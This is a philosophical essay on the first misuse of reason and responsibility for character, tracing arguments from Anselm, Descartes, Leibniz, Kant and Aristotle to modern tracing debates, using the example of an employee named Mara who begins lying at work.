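The devil's case is useful even to readers who do not believe in him, because he stands for whoever did wrong first, with no earlier wrongdoing to help explain it. Most wrongdoing is partly caused by earlier wrongdoing. In Timpe's example, a glutton eats a whole carton of ice cream and then, knowing better, goes back to the freezer for more. Years of gluttony partly explain what he does.

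Anselm holds that God offered every angel perseverance, the gift of remaining good. Some angels lacked it because they did not accept it. Wood gives the example of John offering Tom a horse. If Tom refuses, John has not given him a horse, but Tom can hardly blame John for that.

To explain why an angel would refuse, Anselm imagines building one in stages, as Williams describes in *Be anxious for nothing*. The first angel has only an inclination to advantage, meaning whatever it thinks will make it happy. It wants the greatest advantages it believes it can have, and if those are out of reach, it will settle for lesser ones, even the pleasures of animals. Its will is neither just nor unjust, because it can't want anything else. The next angel has only an inclination to justice, and it deserves no more credit for following it. An angel with both inclinations can be just, by keeping its desire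 for advantage within the limits of justice, or unjust, by ignoring those limits.

The devil had both inclinations. He wanted some real advantage that God did not yet mean him to have. Anselm does not say what it was, but he thinks that the good angels later received it as a reward. So both inclinations were good, and so was the thing the devil wanted. He went wrong by pursuing it at the expense of justice.

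This defence of premise 2 is better than Augustine's. Mara's wish to avoid embarrassment and her respect for the truth are both harmless parts of her endowment. She misused her reason by letting the wish override the respect for truth. Nobody gave her that ordering, and we can describe what she did wrong without finding any fault in what she received.

Anselm also relies much less on privation. Williams points out that for Anselm an evil will is as real as a good one, and a turn from generosity to greed is as real as the reverse. Only injustice itself, the lack of justice where it ought to be, is nothing. In an unjust person, depraved desires do the damage, just as wind and waves drive a ship aground when it has lost its rudder. Anselm even accepts that in one sense the devil received his evil will from God, who gave him the power to will and did not stop him from using it. But he holds that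 God is not to blame, because the devil made the choice.

Anselm explains how a good creature could choose badly and what would attract it to the bad choice, but not why the devil gave in to the attraction when other angels with the same two inclinations did not. He says only that the devil willed it, and that no other cause moved him.

### Descartes on error

René Descartes raised the problem again in 1641, this time about error. Earlier in his *Meditations on First Philosophy*, he argues that God exists and does not deceive us. In the Fourth Meditation he has to explain how a mind that such a God created can be mistaken. He first suggests that he stands somewhere between God and nothingness, and makes mistakes because he has a share in nothingness. He finds this unsatisfactory because error is a privation, a lack of knowledge that he ought to have, and God could have made him so that he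 never erred.

His own explanation goes roughly as follows.

1. Judgement involves two faculties. The intellect presents ideas, and the will affirms them, denies them or withholds judgement.
2. The intellect by itself makes no mistakes, because merely having an idea does not amount to claiming anything. It is limited, but God did not owe him a larger one.
3. The will has no such limits. It can affirm or deny whatever comes before the mind, and Descartes thinks it is what makes him most like God.
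4. When the intellect perceives something clearly and distinctly, the will has a strong inclination to assent. Assent of this kind is free, and it is always correct.
5. But the will reaches further than the intellect. Descartes can also assent to things that he does not perceive clearly, and this is how he falls into error.
6. The privation therefore lies in his use of the will. It does not lie in the faculty that God gave him, or in God's contribution to the act.

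Descartes cannot help judging that he exists, since he sees clearly that his existence follows from his thinking. But at this stage of the *Meditations* he has no good reason to say whether the thing that thinks is a body, so he ought not to judge. If he guessed correctly, he would still have misused his freedom, because understanding ought to come before the will's decision.

The idea that owning up would only have worried people occurred to Mara and suited her. She accepted it without seeing clearly that it was true, when she could have waited. Nothing was wrong with her intellect or her power to decide. The Fourth Meditation supports this use of Descartes's theory, because he says there that the will's overreach leads him to sin as well as to err. He might still have objected, since he says in the synopsis of the *Meditations* that he is discussing mistakes about truth and not sin.

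Near the end, Descartes concedes that God could have kept him from error while leaving him free and finite, either by giving him a clear perception of everything he would ever have to judge or by fixing in his memory the rule never to judge without one. He admits that this would have made him more perfect, considered on his own. But he replies that the universe as a whole may be more perfect if some of its parts are liable to error, and that he should thank God for what he received instead of complaining about what he did not. This reply works only if God owed him nothing more. A mother who could have taught her son to check his facts, but did not bother, could not defend herself by saying that he should be grateful for his intelligence, because she owed him that teaching too.

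### Gassendi's objections

The priest and philosopher Pierre Gassendi wrote one of the sets of objections that Descartes published with the *Meditations*. Gassendi compares Descartes's appeal to the perfection of the whole to saying that a state is better if some citizens are wicked than if all are good. He also thinks Descartes has answered the wrong complaint. Nobody expects an unlimited intellect, but that doesn't explain why God gave us one that is confused and unreliable even about the few things he wanted us to judge.

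His most important objection is that the will does not reach further than the intellect, because we cannot will anything of which we have no idea. When we judge wrongly, he argues, the intellect has perceived something badly and the will has followed it. If he is right, errors begin in the intellect, whose limits Descartes had excused, and the will does nothing wrong in following it.

Descartes replies that we need some idea of a thing to judge it, but that we often judge more than we understand. Someone who has an apple, without knowing it is poisoned, can perceive that it smells and looks pleasant. He does not perceive that it is good to eat, but because he wants it, he judges that it is. This answers Gassendi's point about how far the will reaches, and it also describes self-serving reasoning well. But it brings back the original difficulty, because the man wanted the apple before he judged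 it, and his wanting it explains his judgement. If he did not choose his appetite, part of the explanation of his error is what he was given.

Gassendi had also said that we have less power to avoid making mistakes than to avoid persisting in them. Descartes uses this against him, asking how anyone who has judged wrongly could begin to resist the judgement if the will always follows the intellect. Gassendi could have answered that new evidence changes people's minds. In the end Descartes appeals to his own experience of being free, and tells Gassendi that he is welcome not to be free if he prefers. This will not persuade anyone who disagrees. Mara may feel that she could have questioned her excuse, but she might feel the same if her fear of her manager had made questioning it impossible.

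### Leibniz on the limits of creatures

Leibniz accepts that the explanation lies in what creatures are. In the *Theodicy* he says that creatures are imperfect before they sin, because they are limited by nature. They cannot know everything, so they can make mistakes and do wrong. He compares them to loaded boats on a river. The current moves all of them, but the heavier ones go more slowly because of their own inertia. In the same way, everything positive in what a creature does comes from God, and the shortfall comes from the creature's limits. These limits belong to the idea of each creature. God did not choose them, and he can no more change them than he can make a triangle with four sides.

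This may help to clear the maker, but it puts the fault back in the endowment. An agent has its limits before it uses any of its powers. If Mara's limits were enough to produce her first excuse, the excuse came from her endowment, and premise 2 is false even if nobody could have given her a better endowment. Her excuse would no more be a misuse of reason than the boat's slowness is a misuse of the current. If her limits were not enough, they explain only how she could go wrong, which Augustine had already explained by saying that creatures come from nothing. Kant later rejected the appeal to limits because it would leave nobody guilty of moral evil.

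In a recent version, Seeman (2025) argues in *Lucifer's disordered love and the first-person perspective* that no creature can have God's own first-person awareness of what is good in God. The devil knew his own goods from the inside and God's only from the outside, so the two appeared to him very differently. Seeman thinks this gave the devil a genuine conflict of values for which God is not culpable, because even an omnipotent God could not create a creature without this limit. People have a similar limit. Mara feels her own embarrassment, but she has to work out how her lie harms her colleagues. Still, every angel would have had this limit and not every angel fell, so it explains why the devil would find his own goods tempting better than it explains why he gave in.

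### Carelessness and mystery

Two modern philosophers have tried to explain the first misuse without finding any fault in what the agent was given. Scott MacDonald, who draws on Augustine, thinks the first misuse was careless practical reasoning. He describes a man who goes for coffee with a colleague because he does not think of his promise to take his children to the park. According to MacDonald, the fallen angels made a similar mistake. They believed that God was the highest good, but they did not attend to that belief when they chose a lesser good that they also wanted. MacDonald holds that failing to attend is not a positive action and so needs no positive explanation. He thinks the angels are still responsible because they could have taken their belief into account.

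Wood objects that we expect such lapses when little is at stake. An angel who fails to attend to God's goodness is more like a regular museum visitor who sees the *Mona Lisa*, wants it, and happens not to consider that it is under guard or that stealing is wrong. The objection is strong for angels but weak for people, who often overlook important things, especially when tired or frightened. Mara could easily have spent that evening thinking about her manager rather than about honesty.

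But a failure to attend sometimes does need explaining. If the man forgot the park because he finds his children boring, we would blame him more. If nothing explains his forgetting, it looks more like something that happened to him, and it is less clear why he is to blame.

Katherin Rogers, who defends Anselm, accepts that nothing before the devil's choice explains why he preferred one option to the other. He had reasons for both, and he brought about the choice by his own conscious efforts. Rogers calls the unexplained preference a mystery but says it is not logically impossible.

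Critics answer that if nothing about the devil explains his preference, he was just unlucky. Robert Kane has also tried to answer this worry in his own theory of undetermined choices. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Freedom and Self-Creation*, a review of Rogers's later book, reports that she regards the dispute about luck as a battle of intuitions. She also holds that it is useless to estimate how probable such a choice is. This position is hard to hold for anyone who accepts Cotta's claim that most people misuse reason. If first choices had no probabilities, it would be strange for so many people to go wrong, and in such similar ways.

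Intellectualist accounts place freedom mainly in the intellect, as MacDonald's does, and voluntarist accounts place it mainly in the will, as Rogers's does. Critics often complain that voluntarists leave free choices unexplained. Timpe argues that intellectualists are not much better off, because they too have to accept something arbitrary in their account of the first sin.

### Whether the first misuse could make sense to the agent

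Wood thinks Anselm has shown how the devil could choose badly, but not why the choice would have made sense to him. If someone chose a piece of cake over a fortune, saying that he was free and wanted the cake would not explain his choice. We would ask how much he wanted each. But the strength of the devil's first desires came from God. If God made him prefer the forbidden good, God seems to be at fault. If God made him prefer perseverance, the devil acted against his own preferences. If God made him want both about equally, God put him where he could easily fall and then punished him for falling.

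To escape this, Wood borrows economists' model of consumer choice. A shopper with a fixed budget chooses between burgers and hot dogs, and the best choice is the combination the shopper likes most among those the budget allows. For angels, the two goods are perseverance and the forbidden good, and the budget could be a limited amount of attention. God sets the angels' preferences and how much of the budget each good uses. He starts every angel at a combination that favours perseverance, and an angel falls if it gives too much of its attention to the forbidden good.

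Barnwell (2017), in *The 'harder problem' of the devil's fall is still a problem*, replies that an angel who falls moves to a lower curve than the one it started on. The model assumes that a shopper always prefers a higher curve, so no angel following it would choose to fall. A change in the angel's preferences could make the fall rational, but then we would need to know what changed them.

Mara's first excuse is less puzzling than the devil's sin, because it is easy to see why a frightened newcomer would prefer a comforting excuse to an embarrassing admission. Her fear, her quick wits and her ignorance of where small lies lead help to explain it, and none of them is a vice. But her quick wits, at least, came from her endowment, so her dishonesty owed something to what she received and did not come from her use of reason alone.

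A defender of premise 2 should make the weaker claim that nothing in Mara's endowment was already a vice, and that her dishonesty developed only because she reasoned badly when she could have reasoned well. A compatibilist may accept this because Mara had the skill to see through her excuse and would have used it if she had cared a little more about the truth. A libertarian will add that she could have seen through the excuse that evening with exactly the same fear, wits and concern for the truth.

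## Kant: a bad disposition as the agent's own choice

Anselm thought that the devil went wrong by putting advantage before justice, but could not say why. Immanuel Kant also thought that evil consists in putting two good things in the wrong order. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he argued that a bad person has freely adopted a rule that puts self-love before morality. If he is right, Mara is to blame for the disposition behind her lies as well as for the lies.

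Kant had not always thought this. Ten years earlier he explained evil by the limits of created beings, much as Leibniz had.

### How Kant changed his mind

In his lectures on religion of 1783–84, Kant asked how evil could exist if God is holy and hates it. *Judging The Inner Judge* (Muchnik 2026) quotes his answer. Kant said that God gave people no predisposition to evil. God made them free and gave them animal instincts that their understanding had to learn to control, and they were bound to go wrong at first. Evil is only the incomplete development of the good, with no "germ" of its own, and it will end when the human species has fully developed. Kant said that the evil in any one person exists "on account of the limits necessary to every creature". On this view, Mara's first excuse was a beginner's mistake.

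In *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), one of his *Essays*, Kant says that nature intended human beings to produce by their own reason everything beyond their animal existence. It gave them neither horns nor claws, and even the goodness of their will was to be their own work. This suggests that a bad will is their own work too. But Kant also thanks nature for human vanity, greed and love of power, because people would never have developed their talents without them. Muchnik thinks the God behind this plan resembles a great manipulator who sacrifices individuals for the progress of the species. Premise 4 would not protect such a God, because he relies on people's bad tendencies to carry out his plan.

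"Conjectural Beginning of Human History" (1786) retells the opening of Genesis as a guess about how reason first developed. Adam and Eve stop living by instinct alone when they try a fruit outside their natural diet. With the fig leaf they begin to control a desire. They learn to expect the future and finally realise that they are ends in themselves and not mere means. But reason is weak at first and conflicts with strong animal desires, so vices appear that were impossible before. Kant concludes that the history of nature begins with good, because it is God's work, and the history of freedom begins with evil, because it is the work of human beings.

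Kant ends the essay by advising people who are tempted to complain about the state of the world not to blame providence. They should not blame a crime of their first parents either, since nobody can inherit a voluntary act. Each person should regard what Adam and Eve did as his own act, because he would have done the same in their circumstances, and take full responsibility for the ills that come from misusing his reason.

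That last reason is weak. A juror may believe he would have stolen the bread if he had been as hungry as the defendant, but he has not stolen anything. And if everyone would have misused reason in Adam's place, the misuse may have come from Adam's situation or from the reason he was given. Kant already held that the misuse is our own, but did not yet have a good argument for it.

By 1791 Kant had rejected the appeal to limits. His essay "On the Miscarriage of All Philosophical Trials in Theodicy" considers three defences of God: that what looks bad is not really bad, that it follows unavoidably from the nature of things, and that creatures did it and not the creator. Kant objects to the second defence because, if wrongdoing follows from the limits of a finite nature, nobody is to blame for it and we should stop calling it moral evil. This objection applies to his own lectures as much as to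 Leibniz.

Kant thinks the third defence fails for the same reason. The advocate says God only permitted human wrongdoing, because he could not prevent it without damaging some higher end. Kant replies that the wrongdoing would then have its source in the limits of human nature, so human beings would not be responsible for it either. But even if God could not prevent the wrongdoing without damaging a higher end, human beings might still have been able to avoid it. Leibniz's officer cannot stop the fight without leaving his post, but the two soldiers may still be able to refrain from fighting.

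Kant concluded that no defence of this kind can succeed, because human reason cannot know how the world we experience relates to God's wisdom. He admired Job for admitting this ignorance, while Job's friends insisted that his sufferings must be punishments. So when Kant argued two years later that people are responsible for their own bad dispositions, he no longer thought philosophy could clear God of blame.

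Scholars disagree about what changed Kant's mind. As Muchnik reports, Sam Duncan credits Carl Christian Eberhard Schmid, who published *Versuch einer Moralphilosophie* ("Attempt at a Moral Philosophy") in 1790. Schmid objected that wrongdoing caused by human limitations would have no moral significance, because it would result from factors outside our control. Robert Gressis points instead to a change within Kant's own ethics. In the 1780s Kant saw inclinations as tempters that we should defeat and, if possible, get rid of. By 1793 he thought that they were good in themselves and that evil consists in our collusion with temptation, so blaming the nature of things was just another way of making excuses.

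Muchnik thinks neither explanation addresses the prior question of why Kant defended God in this way at all. Kant had already confined human knowledge to possible experience in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Muchnik reads the 1791 essay as Kant's judgement on his earlier self. The old defence had attracted Kant because it seemed to make the whole world intelligible and also let people think well of themselves.

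Muchnik admits that this is partly conjecture, and as far as he knows Kant never acknowledged the mistake. Duncan's explanation fits the dates well, since Schmid's book appeared a year before the essay. The two explanations are compatible, because Duncan's is about why Kant gave up the old defence and Muchnik's is about why he had found it attractive. Schmid's objection is a good one whether or not it changed Kant's mind.

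### What a bad person has done

For Kant, a maxim is a rule that a person acts on, whether or not she has put it into words. Mara's might be to lie whenever the truth would embarrass her. Kant holds that a desire can move a free agent to act only if she has made it part of a maxim. The Kant scholar Henry Allison named this claim the incorporation thesis. Mara's fear of embarrassment therefore could not make her lie unless she treated it as a good enough reason for lying.

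For Kant, a predisposition (*Anlage*) is part of what makes us human, and he lists three. Animality covers the drives for self-preservation, sex and company. Humanity is the capacity to use reason in pursuit of happiness, which we judge by comparing ourselves with other people. Personality is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient reason for acting. All three are good and part of what we are given. People can graft vices onto the first two, such as drunkenness onto animality and envy onto humanity, but neither predisposition produces vices by itself.

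A propensity (*Hang*) is a readiness to develop some desire. Someone may have a propensity for alcohol before she has ever tasted it. Kant says that a propensity can be innate, but that we can also think of a bad one as something people have brought on themselves.

For Kant, a disposition (*Gesinnung*) is the most basic ground on which a person adopts her maxims. He uses the word much more narrowly than usual, because he thinks each person has only one disposition, which governs her whole use of freedom. A timid temperament would not count as a disposition in this sense, but a rule of putting one's own comfort before duty would.

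Kant also denies that a disposition can be partly good and partly evil. The moral law applies to every action, so anyone who allows herself exceptions has not made it her highest rule. By this severe standard, Mara's scrupulous honesty with her friends would not count in her favour if she were honest only because it required no sacrifice.

Kant thinks everyone cares about both the moral law and her own happiness. An evil person obeys the law only as far as her happiness allows, instead of pursuing happiness only as far as the law allows. Kant reaches this account after rejecting two others. He denies that evil lies in our natural desires, because we did not create them and they give us opportunities for virtue as well as vice. He also denies that it lies in a reason that rejects morality altogether, because even the worst people recognise the moral law.

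Some critics complain that this leaves no room for people who do evil for evil's sake. Allen Wood (not the Wood who wrote about Anselm) answers them in a chapter of *Kant's Anatomy of Evil*, edited by Anderson-Gold and Muchnik (2010). He thinks Kant was instead ruling out a being that is responsible for obeying the moral law but has no reason to obey it. Such a being might do terrible harm, but condemning its choices as evil would make no sense. A person who does wrong just because it is wrong still has a reason to do right, so Kant can condemn her.

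People can also behave well while putting self-interest above the moral law. Kant mentions someone who is truthful on principle because it spares her the worry of keeping her lies consistent. A colleague of Mara's who reasoned this way would have a much better record than Mara but the same disposition.

Kant describes three degrees of the propensity to evil. The first is frailty, which Mara would show if she sincerely resolved to own up but gave way when her manager walked in. The second is impurity, which she would show if she owned up but needed a further motive, such as the hope of praise for her honesty. The third is depravity, which she would show if she made it a rule to put self-love before morality. Kant calls the guilt unintentional in the first two cases and deliberate in the third.

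Kant adds that depraved people deceive themselves. If their actions happen to do no harm, they may have a clear conscience and take credit for their good luck. They do not ask whether they would have had the same vices as other people if inability, temperament, training and circumstances had not prevented it. Kant says nobody is responsible for these four factors.

This limits how much of Mara's vice Kant can attribute to her. If his theory is right, she is responsible for putting her comfort before the truth. But her temperament and training help to determine whether that ranking leads to dishonesty, to cowardice or to nothing noticeable. Her honest colleague may have made the same basic choice but been luckier in temperament and training.

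### How a disposition can be both innate and chosen

Kant argues that we choose our dispositions. In his view, people are morally responsible only for what they do. If Mara's disposition were a natural impulse or something her maker gave her, it would not be her doing and could not make her morally evil. So if she is evil, she must have made herself so. Kant writes that, morally speaking, a human being "must make or have made himself into whatever he is".

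Yet nobody remembers choosing a disposition. Kant thinks we can see signs of evil as soon as people begin to use their freedom, and any choice a child makes would already express a disposition. He concludes that the choice of a disposition did not take place in time.

To make sense of this, Kant distinguishes two senses of "act": adopting a highest maxim, and doing a particular thing in accordance with that maxim, such as telling a lie. The propensity to evil is an act in the first sense, and it is the ground of every bad act in the second. Kant calls it innate because we have to think of it as present from birth, before any use of freedom that we can observe. But birth did not cause it, and each of us is responsible for it because it is a use of freedom. On this view, Mara chose the propensity, though not on any particular day, and did not receive it from anyone.

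Kant thinks the worst explanation of evil is that we inherited it from Adam and Eve. He says we should regard every bad action as if the person had fallen into it straight from innocence, whatever habits and causes came before it. Even if Mara lies almost without noticing by the age of forty, Kant would say that she still has a duty to do better and must therefore be able to.

### Objections to Kant's account

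It is hard to see what a choice outside time could explain. When we choose, we usually consider options, decide and then act, which takes time. It is also unclear how a timeless choice is connected to the young woman who spent an evening making excuses. Kant accepts that the ultimate ground of our maxims is "inscrutable to us".

Wood defends Kant by arguing that no theory could fully explain evil. If Mara's reasons completely justified her lie, it would not have been evil. If earlier causes completely explained it, she could not have done anything else and would not have been responsible. A compatibilist would reject the second claim.

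Even if Wood is right, he only excuses Kant for leaving the choice unexplained. He gives no reason to believe that anyone made it. Kant's argument shows at most that if people are to blame for their dispositions, they must have chosen them. A sceptic can accept this and conclude that nobody is to blame, because nobody chose their disposition.

It is also hard to see how anyone could reverse a choice made outside time, since Mara would presumably have to reform on some particular day. Kant says we cannot root out the propensity to evil by human powers, but must be able to overcome it because we are free. Anderson-Gold and Muchnik, introducing Gordon Michalson's chapter, explain that he argues Kant has no philosophical account of such a change and relies instead on the Bible's language of rebirth and a "new man".

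Kant says that even the best people have the propensity to evil. But a trait that everyone has from birth looks like part of the human endowment. Cotta's point that nobody has ever attained wisdom raised a similar doubt about reason. Kant replies that evil does not follow from the concept of a human being, so it is not a necessary part of what we are. He says we know from experience that it is universal, and cites unprovoked cruelty in stateless societies, secret falsity between close friends in civilised countries, and the constant readiness of nations for war.

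These examples show that wrongdoing is common, but they don't show that everyone has the same bad maxim. Kant himself says we cannot observe other people's maxims and cannot always observe our own. Patrick Frierson, in another chapter of the collection, prefers Kant's pessimism partly because more optimistic theories encourage people to excuse themselves by blaming ignorance or social conditions. That may be a reason to act as if Kant were right, but it is not evidence that he was.

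Allison and Wood have each tried to explain why the propensity to evil would be universal. Allison does so in *Kant's Theory of Freedom* (1990) and again in a later paper, "On the Very Idea of a Propensity to Evil". Like Kant, he assumes that a person's propensity must be either to good or to evil. Someone with a propensity to good would spontaneously prefer the demands of morality to her own needs. No creature with bodily needs does this, so every human being has a propensity to evil.

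Wood gives a social explanation. He thinks that evil comes from how we use the predisposition to humanity, which leads us to measure our happiness against other people's. At first we want to be their equals, but then we fear that they want to be above us, so we try to get above them first. In *Kant's Ethical Thought* (1999), Wood identifies the propensity to evil with what Kant had called "unsocial sociability" in 1784, our tendency to need other people's company and also resist it.

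If Allison is right, everyone must have the propensity to evil. But if having needs is enough to give someone the propensity, it comes from her limits as a creature, and Kant's objection of 1791 applies. Allison could answer that needs only make temptation possible, and that giving in to it is still a choice. Then his argument would no longer show that everyone makes that choice.

Wood's explanation fits Mara's case better, since she lied to protect her standing at work. It also fits Kant's remark later in *Religion* that people corrupt one another simply by living together. Nobody chooses to grow up among other people, but Wood says that situations give people the occasion for evil choices without causing them. This keeps the choices free but leaves the same gap as Allison's argument, because we would expect at least a few people to resist. It also becomes harder to see why anyone is to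 blame for the propensity as either account better explains why everyone has it.

Another objection comes from Kant's own theory of choice. If free choices always rest on maxims, Mara must have chosen her highest maxim on the basis of a still higher one, and so on without end. A similar regress arises for anyone who says we are responsible only for what we have chosen. Kant sees the problem and says we cannot help asking why someone adopted her first maxim, but can never know. If Mara had no reason for adopting hers, the choice seems as arbitrary as the devil's does on Rogers's account, even though her whole moral character depends on it.

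Allison's work suggests a way to avoid the regress, by denying that the first choice is a separate event. On this reading, Mara's disposition is the rule her particular choices imply, and she commits herself to it by making them. When she accepted the excuse on the evening of her first lie, she adopted the rule of putting her comfort before the truth, rather than following an earlier decision to do so. She could abandon that rule by starting to choose differently.

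This view makes better sense of Mara's case than a choice outside time does. But if her disposition exists only in her choices, it cannot explain the first of them, and we have no new reason to believe premise 3, that her use of reason that evening was up to her.

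## Character formed by one's own past conduct

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle traces bad character to conduct that people can remember, whereas Kant held Mara responsible for her disposition because of a choice she could not remember making. Aristotle says that men become unjust by cheating and self-indulgent by spending their time in drinking bouts, much as athletes become good at their event by practising it. On this view, Mara's dishonesty at forty is her own because her lies produced it. Premise 3, that her use of reason was up to her, then has to be true only of the years when she could still have stopped lying.

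### Aristotle's argument

Aristotle argues for this in the fifth chapter of Book III, in roughly these steps.

1. People's unjust acts are voluntary before they have an unjust character.
2. Repeated acts of one kind produce a lasting state of the same kind.
3. Everyone knows this, apart from the "thoroughly senseless".
4. Someone who knowingly does what will make him unjust becomes unjust voluntarily.

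So unjust people are unjust voluntarily, and we may blame them for it.

Bobzien (2014), in *Choice and Moral Responsibility in Nicomachean Ethics iii 1-5*, explains that an act is voluntary, in the sense used here, when it originates in the agent and the agent knows the relevant particulars. A fencer who does not know that the button has come off his sword injures his friend involuntarily. Ignorance of general truths, such as what is worth aiming at, is no excuse. Mara knew that she had made the mistake and that her account of it was false, so her first lie was voluntary even if she had persuaded herself that it was harmless.

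Mara could tell that lie at twenty-two without already being a liar, so her lies could still have produced her dishonesty. *Aristotle contra Plato on the Voluntariness of Vice* (Kamtekar, 2019) argues that Aristotle relies on a distinction between performing actions of a certain type and having a character of that type. A learner, for example, can play a wrong note without having the settled faults of a bad pianist.

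Aristotle thinks unjust people may be unable to become just even if they wish to. He compares them to a man who has made himself ill by loose living and disobeying his doctors. The man could once have stayed well, but he has thrown away his chance, like someone who has let go of a stone and cannot get it back. On Kant's view, if Mara ought to reform, she must be able to. Aristotle can accept that by forty she is unable to, and still blame her. Bobzien defends Aristotle by pointing out that if we could blame people only for what they can undo, we could not blame a killer unless he could bring his victim back to life.

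Unlike the sick man, who had doctors to warn him, Mara had nobody to warn her. Almost everyone knows that practice forms habits, but people can know this without recognising their own behaviour as practice. Each of Mara's lies seemed to her an exception, with its own excuse. Aristotle would probably answer that some ignorance is a person's own fault. He has in mind people who break a law they could easily have learned about, and Bobzien's modern example is a man who dumps dioxin at a public rubbish site without checking whether this is legal. If Mara avoided asking herself whether she was getting used to lying, her ignorance resembles his. If the question never occurred to her, it is harder to say that she knowingly did what would make her dishonest.

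Aristotle also claims more than he needs when he says that anyone who behaves unjustly must want to be an unjust person. Smokers, for example, know that smoking may damage their lungs, but they do not want the damage. On Bobzien's reading, a vice is voluntary because it is the foreseeable result of many voluntary acts. This view is more plausible and seems to be enough for blame.

Aristotle's last piece of evidence is how we treat bodily defects. We pity a man who was born blind, but everyone would blame a man who went blind through drink. Aristotle infers that if we blame people for their vices, those vices must be in their power too. This inference assumes that our habits of blame are sound, but people have often blamed others for things they could not help. The comparison is still useful for working out what would excuse Mara. She would have to prove that her dishonesty is like blindness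 from birth.

Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle thinks blame for a vicious person's later acts depends on this history. Carron (2019), in *Aristotle on Blaming Animals*, argues that it does. On his reading, once a vice is fixed, the agent no longer controls the acts that result from it, and we blame adults for those acts because their earlier voluntary acts formed the vice. Bobzien disagrees. On her reading, if Mara lies at forty, knowing what she is doing and with nobody forcing her, that alone makes the lie voluntary, and it doesn't matter that she could once have turned back. Her history matters only when we blame her for being dishonest rather than for telling this lie. Bobzien's reading better fits Aristotle's definition of a voluntary act, which does not mention the power to do otherwise.

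### Whether people control what seems good to them

Aristotle then considers the objection that everyone pursues what appears good to him, and that how things appear depends on his character and not on his will. To Mara at forty, for example, a smooth evasion just looks like the sensible thing to do.

Aristotle argues that if each of us is somehow responsible for our own character, we are also somehow responsible for how things appear to us. If we are not, then nobody is responsible for doing wrong, and seeing what is truly good is a natural gift, like good eyesight, that a person is either born with or never has. But then virtue is no more voluntary than vice, since good people did not give themselves this gift.

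Kamtekar thinks Aristotle's chapter is aimed at Plato's view that vice deserves pity rather than blame because vice is contrary to our wish for our own good. Aristotle's reply works well against anyone who pities the wicked but still gives the virtuous credit for their virtue. But it does not answer a critic who is willing to give up praise along with blame, as Galen Strawson's regress argument would require.

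Grgić (2017), in *Aristotle on Co-causes of One's Dispositions*, believes that Aristotle was also answering this more general critic, and had to, because Aristotle himself holds that the good appears to people according to their characters. On Grgić's reading, acting for a goal is up to us, and by doing so we produce and maintain both the disposition and our idea that the goal is worth pursuing. Each time Mara lied to protect her standing at work, that standing came to seem a little more worth lying for. This plausibly explains how a bad goal becomes entrenched, but not why it attracted her in the first place.

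Aristotle concludes cautiously that "we are ourselves somehow partly responsible for our states of character". The Greek word translated as "partly responsible" means something like "co-causes", but he does not name the other cause. Many scholars have supposed that it is nature, or nature together with upbringing. David Furley, by contrast, thought that for Aristotle only a man's own actions establish his dispositions.

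Grgić rejects the idea that anyone or anything shares our responsibility. He thinks the other cause is the goal we act for. Aristotle elsewhere calls something a co-cause when a good cannot come about without it, as a patient cannot get well without taking the medicine. A full explanation of his recovery mentions both taking the medicine and the health he was after, but the health does not reduce his responsibility for taking it. Grgić adds the example of a drunkard with liver disease, whose course depends on his physiology. He alone is responsible for what makes the disease blameworthy, because he could have refrained from starting to drink.

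This reading has support in the text, since Aristotle says a little later that we control the beginning of our dispositions, which would be odd if he thought nature or our parents began them. The liver example is less convincing as an account of responsibility. Suppose one drinker has an ordinary thirst and another has a craving inherited from his father. The craving affects how hard it was for him to refrain, as well as how the disease developed once he had started. We would want to know about it before deciding how much to blame him, even if Aristotle did not mean to include it.

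### The place of upbringing

Elsewhere Aristotle stresses childhood habits. Jay Elliott, in *Colloquium 3 Aristotle on the Voluntariness of Vice*, describes the complaint that this contradicts the chapter on voluntariness, and thinks neither of the usual replies removes the difficulty. Sim summarises these replies in *Colloquium 3 Commentary on Elliott*. Libertarian interpreters emphasise that mature people are free to change their characters after reflection, but neglect what upbringing has already done. Compatibilist interpreters accept that upbringing shapes people's beliefs and desires, but say that actions stemming from these are still voluntary.

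Elliott's own solution is to trace both the power of upbringing and the voluntariness of character to the idea that people acquire virtue and vice by practice. Parents shape children by getting them to practise, and adults shape themselves by practising. So Aristotle need not have contradicted himself. But somebody else sets a child's exercises, so blame depends partly on how much of the practice took place before the child could object.

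Carron reads Aristotle as holding that children act voluntarily, and that we can blame a child for kicking the dog, but that only adults help form their characters in a way that makes them responsible for the result, because only adults know that repeated acts form dispositions. Bobzien adds that people whose characters are not yet settled can already have goals, deliberate and choose, so they can also be blamed. If both are right, there must be a period after childhood, before character settles, when people know that their repeated acts are forming their characters and can still change how they develop.

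Mara had had a decent upbringing and was in that period when she told her first lie. A colleague whose father had taught him from the age of six to cheat shopkeepers would reach the same period with more than ten years of practice at deceit. Aristotle's argument can show that he is responsible for continuing to deceive people, but not for how hard it is to stop. Much of premise 2 is false for someone like him.

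### What Jeff could have foreseen

Aristotle explains responsibility for a present trait or act by the earlier free conduct that led to it, an approach modern philosophers call tracing. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, give the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. By then his reflexes are too poor for him to avoid the accident. We still blame him, because he controlled whether he got drunk. Tracing also requires that he could have been expected to know what might follow, and everyone knows that drink impairs driving. Compatibilists and incompatibilists can both accept this, each with their own account of control.

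Manuel Vargas argued that the demand for knowledge creates a problem. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), he describes Jeff, a middle manager who has to tell a group of long-serving employees that they have lost their jobs. Jeff does it rudely and inconsiderately because he is a jerk, which he deliberately became. At fifteen, he had little success with girls and noticed that the boys who did well were jerks, so after some hesitation he began adopting their manners and attitudes. His parents attributed his rudeness to his age and left him alone. Girls began to notice him, perhaps only because he had grown, and within a school year the act had become his character.

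Most people will say that Jeff is responsible for how he treats the employees. Vargas supposes that by middle age Jeff's character leaves him without the control that responsibility requires, so his responsibility has to come from something earlier. But no fifteen-year-old thinking about girls could reasonably foresee that he would one day dismiss people cruelly. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing responsibility back to earlier conduct, change our view of what responsible people need to know, or accept that we are responsible less often than we suppose.

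Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff has lost control. He acts without reflection, but people can act from habit and still respond to reasons. We also normally hold jerks responsible because we assume they could behave better. Fischer and Tognazzini raise a related doubt about another of Vargas's examples, a mother who freezes in terror while an alligator attacks her small son. The more literally we take her paralysis, the less we want to blame her. It is therefore hard to describe a person who clearly could not help what she did and whom we clearly blame for it.

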